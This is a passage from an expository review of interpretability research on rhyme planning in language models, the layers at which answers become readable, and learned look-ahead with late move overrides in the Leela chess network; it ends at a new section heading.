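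Layer 30 is about halfway through the model. Measurements by Csordás and colleagues suggested that information needed for later words has to be ready by about the halfway point. The handoff fits this well, although Csordás and colleagues didn't test Gemma.

### Do the words in between lead up to the rhyme?

Choosing a rhyme in advance helps a model write the line only if the choice also shapes the words before the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen call this shaping backward planning. Maar and colleagues use the same term but define forward planning less strictly. For them, it is enough that the model represents a property of the later word, such as its rhyme.

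They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base and instruction-tuned versions. To steer from one rhyme to another, they added the vector

$$v = 1.5\,\left(\bar{h}_{\text{new}} - \bar{h}_{\text{old}}\right)$$

at a single position and layer, where each $\bar{h}$ is the average state at that position over 85 lines with the given rhyme. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

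Evidence that models choose the rhyme in advance has to come from the words between the end of the first line and the rhyme. Changing the rhyme by intervening on the first line's last word isn't enough. Making the state at "fright" resemble the state at "fear" is almost the same as changing the prompt, and a model that looks up the rhyme at the last moment would follow that change too.

Maar and colleagues tested these words by deleting the first line and the final word, then letting the model fill in the final word again. For example, if the model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick", they checked whether it would complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" or another word with that rhyme. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. When the line had been steered towards a new rhyme, they produced the new rhyme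 about as often. Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with 1 billion parameters plan.

Topic could explain at least part of this more simply. Words that rhyme sometimes also have related meanings, as "night", "light" and "bright" do. A vector averaged over lines ending in these words may carry the topic of light along with the sound. The model might then write "bathed in a golden", which leads to "light" whether or not it had planned the rhyme. Comparing the result with how often other rhymes come up does not rule out this explanation. A control experiment could steer the model with topic alone, using lines about light that end in other sounds.

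The evidence is stronger for Gemma 2 9B, where Maar and colleagues looked at how steering at the line break changes the middle of the second line. In the "brick" couplet, steering made the model prefer "sun and rain" to "every trick" after "enduring". Two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, attend to the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line. Giving only these two heads the outputs they had under steering reproduced 59–93% of the change in preference across four couplets. The model had not yet reached the rhyme word in these cases, so the heads were already helping to direct the line towards it.

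Hanna and Ameisen found much less of this in Qwen3. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of lines. Without steering, the 14B model rhymed in about 60%. The switch is forward planning by their definition, but the experiment has the same weakness as steering the last word.

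A test for backward planning compared lines written with and without steering towards a new rhyme. The final word of each line was removed, and the model completed all the lines while steered towards that rhyme. The lines written with steering were no easier to complete with the new rhyme, although backward planning should have made them easier. A model might not need to prepare for the rhyme, because feature tracing showed that it can retrieve the sound just in time. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching line end make the model attend back to the first line, where it finds the sound.

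These results may not conflict with those of Maar and colleagues. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the first line remained visible and the steering continued, so the model could find the new rhyme even when the words before it fitted badly. Deleting the first line makes small adaptations in those words easier to detect. The Qwen3 models may adapt their words slightly to suit a coming rhyme without depending on this to produce it.

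The Qwen3 models do plan over shorter distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B always wrote "a", while the 14B model wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. Features for words like "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models, which often got the article wrong. The effect was much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed, so the "accountant" features must work largely through later features that choose the article.

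### More layers do not guarantee a choice in advance

Ma and Rui also patched all layers at once at each position. The list below gives their results by number of layers. They report the layer counts of the three largest models, and the other counts are the standard ones for these models.

| Model | Layers | Rhyme switched by patching last word | Rhyme switched by patching line break |
|---|---|---|---|
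| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 59% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 37% | 1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 28 | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | 15% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 79% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 63% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 64 | 76% | 1% |
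| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 75% | 2% |

Thirteen of these models have more than 16 layers, but only one of them uses the line break. Having more than 16 layers, or even 80, is therefore not enough for a model to choose the rhyme in advance this way.

The number of parameters doesn't explain the results by itself either. Qwen3 32B has slightly more parameters and layers than Gemma 3 27B, and Llama 3.1 70B has many more of both. Maar and colleagues could steer Gemma 2 9B at the line break, although it has only 42 layers. Gemma 3 12B is larger and deeper, yet patching its line break never switched the rhyme. These two results come from different methods, but steering and patching agreed in the three models on which Ma and Rui tried both.

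The Gemma models' architecture or training may therefore matter. One difference is that Gemma splits the comma and the line break into two tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama 3 combine them into one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Gemma 3 models also split them but show no handoff.

Qwen3's 4B and 8B models both have 36 layers, so comparing them holds depth fixed. Hanna and Ameisen gave them arithmetic word problems, such as a story in which some dogs leave and one remains, and checked whether each model continued with "there is" or "there are". When the answer was one, the 4B model chose the correct verb slightly less often than chance, while the 8B model always chose it. Extra layers cannot explain the difference, but the larger model's wider vectors may, or it may have learned more from its training.

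The smaller 0.6B and 1.7B models, which both have 28 layers, made errors such as "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb. They could work out the number when they had to write it, but did not use it to choose the verb one word earlier.

Training matters even when depth and size stay the same. In the dog task, only the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models learned to produce "is" reliably, although the base models could also do the arithmetic. On the "a" or "an" task, the base models were slightly better. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the difference comes from the models' training data, since instruction tuning puts more weight on mathematics. They also suggest why planning is rare. While a model trains on existing text, the text supplies the correct "an" even if the model would have written "a", so a failure to plan does not affect the words that follow. Models may therefore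 learn to plan only after they have exhausted easier ways to improve their predictions.

None of this shows that a 16-layer network could choose its rhyme in advance. Llama 3.2 1B is the only model in the table with so few layers, and it is also one of the smallest. The shallowest model with a clear effect at the line break has 42 layers, but it also has about nine times as many parameters as Llama 3.2 1B. Claude 3.5 Haiku can't be compared by depth because Anthropic has not published its number of layers. As with the comparison of Gemma and Llama, only models that share their training and size but differ in depth could separate the effect of depth from that of size.

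A model can fail this test and still rhyme. Patching the last word in Llama 3.1 70B switched the rhyme in 75% of lines, so the model usually found words to rhyme with whichever ending it was given. It could do this without storing anything at the line break.

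## At which layer an answer becomes readable

A model that stores no rhyme at the line break probably chooses one when it has to produce the rhyming word. Researchers can trace such a choice through the layers without removing any, by reading the intermediate states and noting where the answer first appears. Three studies from 2026 do this for multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no verdicts, and the choice between answering a question and saying "I don't know".

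### The layer where the right option takes the lead

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, tested Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice questions, mainly from school science (ARC) and HellaSwag. They applied the logit lens after every layer and computed a decision margin, which is the probability of the correct option minus that of the most probable wrong option. The margin is negative when a wrong option is more probable than the correct one.

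Here is an example with invented probabilities, for one question whose correct answer is B:

| Layer | A | B | C | D | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.60 |
| L4 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| L6 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.30 |
| L8 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.65 |

The margin is first positive at L6, so L6 is the transition point.

Shi and colleagues define the margin with probabilities in their introduction, but their formula averages differences between logits over all questions:

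$$M_l = \text{mean}\big(z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{rival}}\big)$$

Here $z_{\text{right}}$ is the logit of the correct option after layer $l$, and $z_{\text{rival}}$ is the highest logit of any wrong option. The probability and logit versions have the same sign on a single question, but their averages can have opposite signs. If a model gives the correct option probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.01 on three two-option questions, the average is +0.07 in probabilities and −0.61 in logits. The choice of version can therefore move the transition point.

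In all three models, the average margin stays negative through the lower layers and then abruptly turns positive, at L18 in Llama 3 8B, L19 in Llama 2 7B and L30 in Qwen3 4B. Shi and colleagues call the layers before this point the silent phase and the layers after it the decisive phase. The lens readings still change during the silent phase. In Llama 3 8B, one option dominates on nearly every question until about L13, and the predictions then spread over the other options until L18.

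*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found a similar order with the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer. The valid options became the top predictions in the first half of the network, and the model chose among them in the second half. Curth and colleagues point out that the tuned lens predicts what a state will become after further processing, so it is less suited to showing how close the state already is to an answer. The order looks like a search followed by a decision, but the search is very easy when the prompt lists the letters A to D.

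The margin also measures correctness rather than commitment to an option. If a model settles on a wrong option at L10 and keeps it through the last layer, its margin is negative from L10 on. On HellaSwag, the average margin of Llama 2 7B never turns positive, although the model picks an option each time. Tracking the model's final choice across layers would better measure commitment.

### Forecasting a verdict before the model writes it

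Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, did track the model's own answer. They mostly asked Qwen3 4B Instruct, which has 36 layers, whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to fill in a template with the intermediate sums and end with a verdict of yes or no. At every token before the verdict, they used the full model to score both possible endings:

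$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

The model counts as committed from the first token at which $\delta$ favours the eventual verdict by at least 2 (about 88% to 12%) and after which the favourite never changes. On average, commitment came 17–31 tokens before the verdict, depending on the version of the task. In a rerun with stricter formatting, it came 3.5–13.7 tokens before.

The shortest leads are unimpressive. In the parity template, the model is supposed to write "even" or "odd" on the line above the verdict, and a lead of 3.5 tokens is about the distance from that word to the verdict. The model may therefore have settled its answer by writing that word, which already expresses the verdict in other terms.

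This kind of commitment can also be identified only in hindsight. On the original parity task, the leading answer changed 4.3 times per run on average. A simple rule that stopped at the first large and briefly stable lead predicted the verdict only 52% of the time. But just before the verdict, the leading answer always matched what the model then wrote, even on a comparison task where 16% of the model's verdicts were wrong.

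To locate this information in the stack, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear readout at each layer to predict $\delta$ from that layer's state. The readouts were most accurate at layers 20 to 23, with a peak correlation of 0.902 at layer 22. Since $\delta$ comes from running all 36 layers, these readouts predict the complete model's output, and the model could settle its preference in lower or higher layers.

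Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, looked for answers even earlier, in the states at the question, before Gemma 3 4B had written any reasoning. They used two lenses and counted only questions that the model later answered correctly. The answer ranked first somewhere in the question for 89–92% of questions about a single fact and 39–43% of questions that combine two facts. For puzzles about arranging objects in order, the figure was 5–7%, below the 16–20% for a plausible wrong answer. Gemma seems to solve these puzzles while writing out the steps, as one would expect if the search is too long for one pass through its 34 layers. The lenses might also have missed answers in a form they cannot read.

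### Answering or admitting ignorance

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. It defines a margin as the highest logit of any ordinary first token minus the highest logit among 17 tokens that start phrases such as "Unknown" or "Cannot be determined". A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched the full response in 97.6% of cases. On average, the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

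To find the attention heads and MLPs behind this choice, they attached an adjustable gate to each candidate component:

1. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. They added a pressure to close every gate. Components whose gates stayed open count as promoting commitment.
3. They reversed the pressure. Components whose gates stayed closed count as promoting abstention.

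The two groups together form the commit-abstain circuit, which contains a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

Commitment components tend to come earlier than abstention components, and at 60% depth they are more numerous in all ten models. Nguyen and colleagues write that the ratio exceeds two to one in every model by 60–70% depth, but their table lists six models with ratios below two at both depths. The gap between the average positions of the two types varies by model. It is 14% of the depth in Llama 3.1 8B (between four and five layers), 13% in Gemma 3 12B (about six layers), and 2% in Gemma 3 4B (less than one layer).

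On unanswerable questions, the summed contributions favour answering until about 80% of the depth, whether or not the model ends up answering. In the runs that end in abstention, they then fall sharply. Late layers therefore often reverse the early lead for answering, so calling that lead a "commitment" is misleading. Jacopin's prolepsis requires that no later layer corrects the choice, but later layers do correct it in the runs that end in abstention.

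Nguyen and colleagues measure what each component adds directly to the final logits. If an early head marks a question as unanswerable in a form that only later heads use, it scores low on this measure. Abstention may therefore begin in much earlier layers than the trajectories suggest.

### Neither a fixed count nor a fixed proportion

Each share below is the layer number divided by the model's number of layers. Some papers number layers from 0 and others from 1, so a share can be off by about three percentage points.

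| Model | Layers | What happens | Layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | Correct option takes the lead | 18 | 56% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Correct option takes the lead | 19 | 59% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | Correct option takes the lead | 30 | 83% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 36 | Linear readout forecasts the verdict best | 20–22 | 56–61% |
| Ten models of Nguyen and colleagues | varies | Abstaining runs turn away from answering | varies | about 80% |

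The first three rows use the same measure, and they show the answer becoming readable after neither a fixed number of layers nor a fixed proportion of the depth. The two Llama models have similar results, but both have 32 layers, so comparing them can't show whether the number or the proportion is fixed. For the ten models, 80% of the depth would be around layer 22 in Llama 3.2 3B and layer 38 in Gemma 3 12B.

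The two versions of Qwen3 4B have the same number of layers, but their answers become readable eight to ten layers apart. The versions differ in training and were tested on different tasks, and the two studies also measure readability differently. One records the layer at which the output head ranks the right option first, and the other records the layer at which a trained readout works best.

Every layer number in the table is above sixteen, but this is not clear evidence for Jacopin's hypothesis, because all of these models have more than sixteen layers. If the transition in Llama 3 8B scaled with depth, it would fall at L9 in a sixteen-layer network.

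The lens readings give an upper limit on the minimum depth. The first 19 layers of Llama 3 8B and the first 31 of Qwen3 4B are enough to put the correct option ahead on average.

### Readable without being used, and used without being readable

A sharp transition may mark only the layer where an answer takes a form that the output head can read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a lens shows at most what an observer can recover from a state, which may differ from what the model uses.

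Zahedi and colleagues compared the logit lens with the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change at a given layer typically affects the final output, so it can read information before later layers convert it into the form used for output. They asked Gemma 3 4B for facts such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. At the city's name, the state typically appeared among the Jacobian lens's top five words from layer 7 but among the logit lens's only from layer 22, so an experimenter using the logit lens alone would place this step fifteen layers too late.

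The model uses the U.S. state encoded in the vector at "Dallas" to produce its answer. Zahedi and colleagues replaced the "Texas" part of that vector with "California" at layer 21, and made similar swaps for other cities. The model then gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs.

From about layer 23, the state is also readable at the last word of the question. The same swap at that position produced the new capital in at most 8% of pairs. On the Dallas question, it made the model output "California". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that Gemma derives the capital from the information at "Dallas". Another possible explanation is that the last position has too few layers left to get from a state to its capital. Either way, finding "Texas" at the last word doesn't show that the answer depends on it.

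A model can also use information before it becomes readable. When Gemma had to give a word's opposite, replacing the entire state at that word with the state from a prompt containing a different word changed the answer to the new word's opposite in 80% of cases. Yet at layer 4 the Jacobian lens ranked the word about 200th at its own position. In one example, "comfortable" entered the lens's top five only at layer 23, after the information had already reached later positions.

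A readable word can affect the output without being the model's final choice. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5 4B puzzles in which it weighs several candidates in writing. They trained small readouts on the model's state just before it first named a wrong candidate. The readouts identified the candidate it was about to name 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the chance rate of 18.6%.

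The next candidate became readable abruptly, with accuracy rising from 20.4% at layer 16 of 32, no better than chance, to 90.6% at layer 20. This resembles the transitions in the Llama models, but here the model went on to reject the candidate. In a multiple-choice test, the option the model chooses is also the next thing it writes, so a sharp change in the decision margin could reflect preparation to write rather than a decision.

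Han and colleagues also replaced the state at layer 20 with the state from just before another candidate's name. The model then named that other candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the swap. But when Qwen3 8B reasoned about MMLU questions, readouts recovered the final answer much better than the next option the model would mention. The model, task and readout all differed from the first experiment, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

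### Testing the transition by altering layers

Patching can show at which layer an answer reaches the position where the model must give it. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a 28-layer language model chose moves on a game board. The patch replaced the state at the answer position with the state from a board that had a different best move. With the patch at layer 25, the model predicted that other move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without the patch. Patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 changed nothing. The information that determines the move therefore reaches this position after layer 21, but the model could have worked out the move earlier at other positions.

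Zhang and colleagues tried to change verdicts by pushing the state at layer 24 along a direction that predicts $\delta$. Their strongest push moved $\delta$ by only 0.115 on average, while the typical lead was 2.58, and no written verdict changed. The attention heads whose outputs best predicted $\delta$ influenced it no more than randomly chosen heads did. A stronger push might have changed some verdicts, but the experiment gives no evidence that the readable signal controls the verdict.

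Nguyen and colleagues removed each group of components in turn. Without the abstention components, 17.1% of decisions switched from abstaining to answering and 7.8% switched the other way, as expected from their label. Removing the commitment components had the opposite of the expected effect: 31.7% of decisions switched to answering and only 3.4% to abstaining. The gates sort components by how differently they act on answerable and unanswerable questions, so a component's label may not match the direction in which it shifts the decision. Amplifying the components did have the expected effects. Tripling the commitment components' outputs cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 21.0%, and tripling the abstention components' outputs cut answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%. These tests show that the circuit affects the choice, but not that commitment prevails over abstention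 because its components come earlier.

Shi and colleagues tested the transition most directly, by removing layers around L18 in Llama 3 8B. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Layers removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| L16 | 74.8% |
| L17 | 68.7% |
| L18 | 73.7% |
| L19 | 75.9% |
| L16 and L17 | 63.0% |
| L17 and L18 | 59.2% |
| L18 and L19 | 66.6% |

L17, just below the transition, matters most. But on PIQA and BoolQ, two benchmarks with only two options per question, the model did slightly better without L17 than without L19. If L17 were essential for decisions in general, these scores should have fallen too, so it may do something that matters mainly for questions with four options.

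Shi and colleagues also removed layers one at a time, always choosing the one that changed the stream's direction least. They conclude that models can lose some layers from the decisive phase without collapsing, but not layers from the silent phase. However, the procedure mostly removed late layers first, so many were already missing when it reached the silent phase. The collapse could have come from how many layers were missing rather than which ones. Qwen3 4B did not collapse when it lost L2, deep in its silent phase, together with L30–L32.

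They report a correlation of −0.96 between the transition layer and the share of layers that a model can lose before it collapses. The data come from only three models, two of which have almost the same transition layer, so the correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Adding random noise also did more harm in the silent phase, but this may be because noise added in earlier layers passes through more layers that can amplify it.

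Finally, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned shortened versions of Llama 3 8B. After they removed twelve layers, including L17 and L18, fine-tuning partly restored the transition to a positive margin. So neither layer is essential, and the remaining twenty can still learn to favour the right option. Versions with nineteen and eighteen layers did not recover within three passes over the training data. Longer training might have helped, since Gromov and colleagues found that Llama 2 models could still answer MMLU questions after losing close to half their layers.

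## Search and late override in a chess network

Chess requires more search than a multiple-choice question. A move that gives away the queen may be the best one if it forces checkmate soon after, and looking ahead is the most reliable way to find out. Researchers have traced this process through the 15 layers of the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. They found signs of look-ahead, as well as thousands of positions where the network ranks the winning move first at an intermediate layer but not in its output.

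### Why chess suits the question

Leela normally combines its network with a separate search program, which tries out sequences of moves and runs the network on each new position. The network can also play alone, giving every legal move a probability in a single pass. It produces no intermediate output, so any search it does has to happen within its 15 layers.

The network is a transformer whose token positions are the 64 squares of the board. Every position can attend to every other, unlike in a language model. The score of a move depends on the final vectors at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (its target square). If information about a move sits on the same squares in earlier layers, experimenters know where to look for it.

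Researchers also know the right answer several moves deep, because the chess website Lichess publishes millions of puzzles, each with one winning first move and the best line of play that follows. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each side's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. A network that looks ahead should represent that move before it settles on the knight's move to g6.

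### Evidence that the network looks ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a much smaller chess network does not. They made one small change to each position, such as adding a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They chose changes that affected Leela's output a lot and the small network's output very little, because simple rules of thumb should miss such changes. Then they patched Leela's state from its run on the altered position into its run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

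Patching had the largest effect on the altered square in the early layers and on the first move's target square in the last layers. In between, the third move's target square was unusually important. Patching it at L10 lowered the log-odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

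This information has to reach the squares of the first move to affect the choice. One attention head, L12:H12, seems to carry much of it. Jenner and colleagues zeroed the single weight with which the first move's target square attends to the third move's target square. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 attention weights together had a much smaller effect.

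Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between. The researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's target square, which should hide what that piece could do from there. In 60% of the puzzles with longer lines, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5. They also trained a small readout to predict the third move's target square. It was right 92% of the time after L12, compared with 15% for the same readout on a network with random weights.

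These figures describe hard puzzles that Leela solves, so they are weak evidence about ordinary positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, often by capturing a sacrificed piece. In the other puzzles, the effects were generally weaker, and the single weight in L12:H12 mattered less than the other 4,095 combined.

### Longer lines and rival moves

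Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's target square affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh's had little effect, and a readout predicted the seventh move only slightly better than chance, so that move is probably near the limit of the network's look-ahead. In some puzzles, L12H12 carries information from the fifth move's square directly to the first's, skipping the third's, so a longer line doesn't always need extra layers to carry its result back to the first move.

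A full search compares alternative lines as well as following one. Cruz looked for this comparison in 609 puzzles where Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the rival first move, as we would expect if the network compares what follows from each. The groups were small, at 36 to 111 puzzles each, and Cruz cautions that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. In either case, information about later moves influences the first move within 15 layers.

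In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke a newer Leela network, also with 15 layers, into sparse features and found that it processes different candidate moves largely in parallel. Comparing more candidates may therefore need a wider network but not a deeper one.

### Playing strength after each layer

Sandmann and colleagues made each shortened network play chess by using their version of the logit lens, which silences all later layers. The table gives the tournament results in Elo, the standard chess rating. A player rated 400 Elo above an opponent scores about 91% of the game points on average.

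| Last layer used | Elo |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| L0 | 609 |
| L5 | 993 |
| L10 | 1,082 |
| L11 | 1,117 |
| L12 | 1,356 |
| L13 | 1,670 |
| L14 (full network) | 2,268 |

Strength rises quickly up to L5 and then hardly at all until L11. The last three layers add 1,151 points, more than all the layers below them.

The flat stretch includes L10, where patching showed that the third move's square is very important. The two results are compatible because the lens shows only how the network would score its next move, and look-ahead information still on a later move's square may not affect those scores yet. Strength starts to climb at L12, where L12:H12 brings such information to the first move's square. This timing suggests that much of the search happens before the lens can show its result.

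The late layers also reorder the moves rather than only strengthening an early favourite. Up to about L12, the ranking of the moves has little in common with the final ranking, while the spread of probability across moves stays roughly constant. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) also links strong play to late layers, reporting that computation moves to deeper attention layers as the skill level rises.

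### Solutions that disappear from the output

In some puzzles, the right move ranks first after an intermediate layer but not in the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. In one of them, Black can force checkmate by giving up the queen for a piece on f1, but the full network retreats the queen to c8.

| After layer | Queen captures on f1 | Queen retreats to c8 |
|---|---|---|
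| L0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| L11 | 60.3% | 0.06% |
| L12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| L13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| L14 (output) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The network has a second output, the value head, which estimates who will win from a position. It gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture and 0.3% after the retreat. The network can therefore identify the position after the capture as winning for Black, but it doesn't choose the capture.

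The full network solves 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. The paper's figures imply that some earlier layer had solved about 450 of the roughly 1,140 failures. This overstates how many solutions the network had found, because fifteen guesses will include the right move by luck more often than one. In the example, the queen capture already leads after L0, which is far too early for much look-ahead, so the network probably just favours captures at that point.

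Sandmann and colleagues filtered about 900,000 puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had done, which left 23,601 solved and 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The right move ranked first in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles after L13 and in 63.4% after the attention part of L14, so this attention step helped on balance. The final MLP, the only step left, then displaced the right move from first place in all of these puzzles. Since an MLP reads only its own square, it must have changed the choice using information already present there.

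These puzzles make the final layer, L14, look more harmful than it is, because the researchers selected them for a wrong final answer. Across the solved and forgotten sets together, L14 raises the right move to first place in about 5,500 puzzles and removes it from first place in about 3,800. It also adds nearly 600 Elo points in normal play.

### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests to check whether look-ahead fails in these positions and the right move leads for a while by accident. They found look-ahead in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could test this way, counting it as present if patching the third move's square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. A readout predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

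Look-ahead can be present in a network without causing a move's temporary lead. To test whether the lead depended on it, the researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move led after L13. They cut the link in L12:H12 between the squares of the third and first moves, and the right move lost its lead in 29.9% of the puzzles. Cutting the head's most attended other link had this effect in only 5.8%. Cutting the corresponding link in L13:H3 along with the first link, which it partly backs up, raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%.

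Look-ahead was thus necessary for a good part of these solutions. The true share could be higher, because the information may also reach the first move's square by other routes. But a rule of thumb that favours checks and captures could have produced some of the remaining solutions, since most winning moves in the forgotten set are both.

### A preference for safe play

Sacrifices appear in 57% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set, compared with 26% of the solved ones. In the larger set of forgotten puzzles, the network replaces the winning move with a quiet one 68.3% of the time. To see what changes across the layers, Sandmann and colleagues scored moves with handwritten measures from Stockfish 8, an older chess program. Late layers shift probability away from moves that create threats and towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

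To test whether this shift causes the failures, the researchers added a vector to the residual stream after L13 that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The share of puzzles solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, averaged over held-out halves of the general set. At one fixed strength, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same intervention recovered 71.7% of the larger forgotten set, which was not used to choose it.

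The 71.7% doesn't account for damage, because the forgotten set contains no solved puzzles that the push could spoil. The push also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than uncover existing solutions. It makes play more aggressive, which helps in puzzles. But it recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles among the general puzzles, nearly twice the rate for those no layer had solved, and random pushes helped far less. A preference for safe play therefore seems to be a major cause of the override, though nobody has shown how the last MLP implements this preference.

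Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in the newer network. White can checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gives this move only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. They trace the error to features that give too much weight to defence around a pawn on g2. This is only one position, but they reached a similar explanation by a different method.

The network probably learned its caution from ordinary positions, where a sacrifice usually just loses a piece. It is trained to predict how often the search program visits each move, so it could instead be copying a cautious search. But when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move.

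### Had the network settled on the winning move?

After L12, the lens shows the choice of a 13-layer network that nobody trained, and the full network may never have settled on that move. This objection is strong for early layers but weaker for the 63.4% of forgotten puzzles in which the right move still led with only one MLP to go. The details of the lens don't seem to matter much either, since keeping certain constant terms that it normally removes changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. A tuned lens wouldn't settle the question, because it is trained to match the final output and so tends to miss cases where an earlier layer favors a different move.

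However, many of the lost leads were narrow. Where look-ahead was present and the right move led after L13, its median probability was only 39%, so it seems more accurate to say that the network had found the move but not yet decided on it.

Jacopin's claim that no later layer corrects a commitment is trivially true under the first section's definition of commitment. But if commitment means only a strong lead before the output, the queen sacrifice is a counterexample, since it fell from 88% to 6% in two layers. The rise in Gemma's rhymes without L24 and L25 could reflect the same kind of late reversal.

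With 15 layers, Leela can look several moves ahead and still play the right move in most puzzles, so in chess, search and the final choice can be done in fewer than sixteen layers. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks, including some with 10 layers. Late reversals therefore don't depend on reaching a particular layer number.

### From chess to language models

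Leela's network differs from a language model in ways that could matter. It takes in the whole board at once, normalises the residual stream after each addition, and learns from the results of a search program. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) stresses that such a network only imitates recorded search statistics. This training rewards fitting a search into one forward pass, so look-ahead may be stronger in Leela than in a model trained on text. We therefore can't infer how many layers a language model needs to plan a rhyme from the finding that fifteen are enough for chess.

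The override seems less tied to chess, because it requires only a late layer that applies a rule that is right on average, even when earlier layers have found an exception. Phi-4-Reasoning lost correct answers between its intermediate layers and its output, and Sandmann and colleagues cite language models that lose correct answers after seeing false examples in the prompt. They have not tested whether the causes are the same, and they suggest comparing Leela with language models that normalise the residual stream differently.

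In normal use, Leela's search program corrects most of these errors. With a limit of 2,048 positions, the engine plays the right first move in 99.1% of the forgotten puzzles. A language model that answers in a single pass has no search program to correct its errors.

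## How many layers search needs: proofs and trained networks

The chess network looks several moves ahead with 15 layers, but a shallower network might do the same. For simpler kinds of search, researchers have proved how the required number of layers grows with the size of the problem. Their proofs cover every network of a given kind, trained or not.

The proofs mostly treat search as finding a way through a graph, a set of points (vertices) joined by links (edges). The family stories that Curth and colleagues used are graphs, with people as vertices and relations as edges. A proof that some number of layers is enough only has to construct one network of that depth that does the task, while a proof that fewer layers are not enough has to rule out every shallower network. The second kind of proof has to limit the width of the networks, since a wide enough layer could store all the answers.

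### Following a chain by doubling

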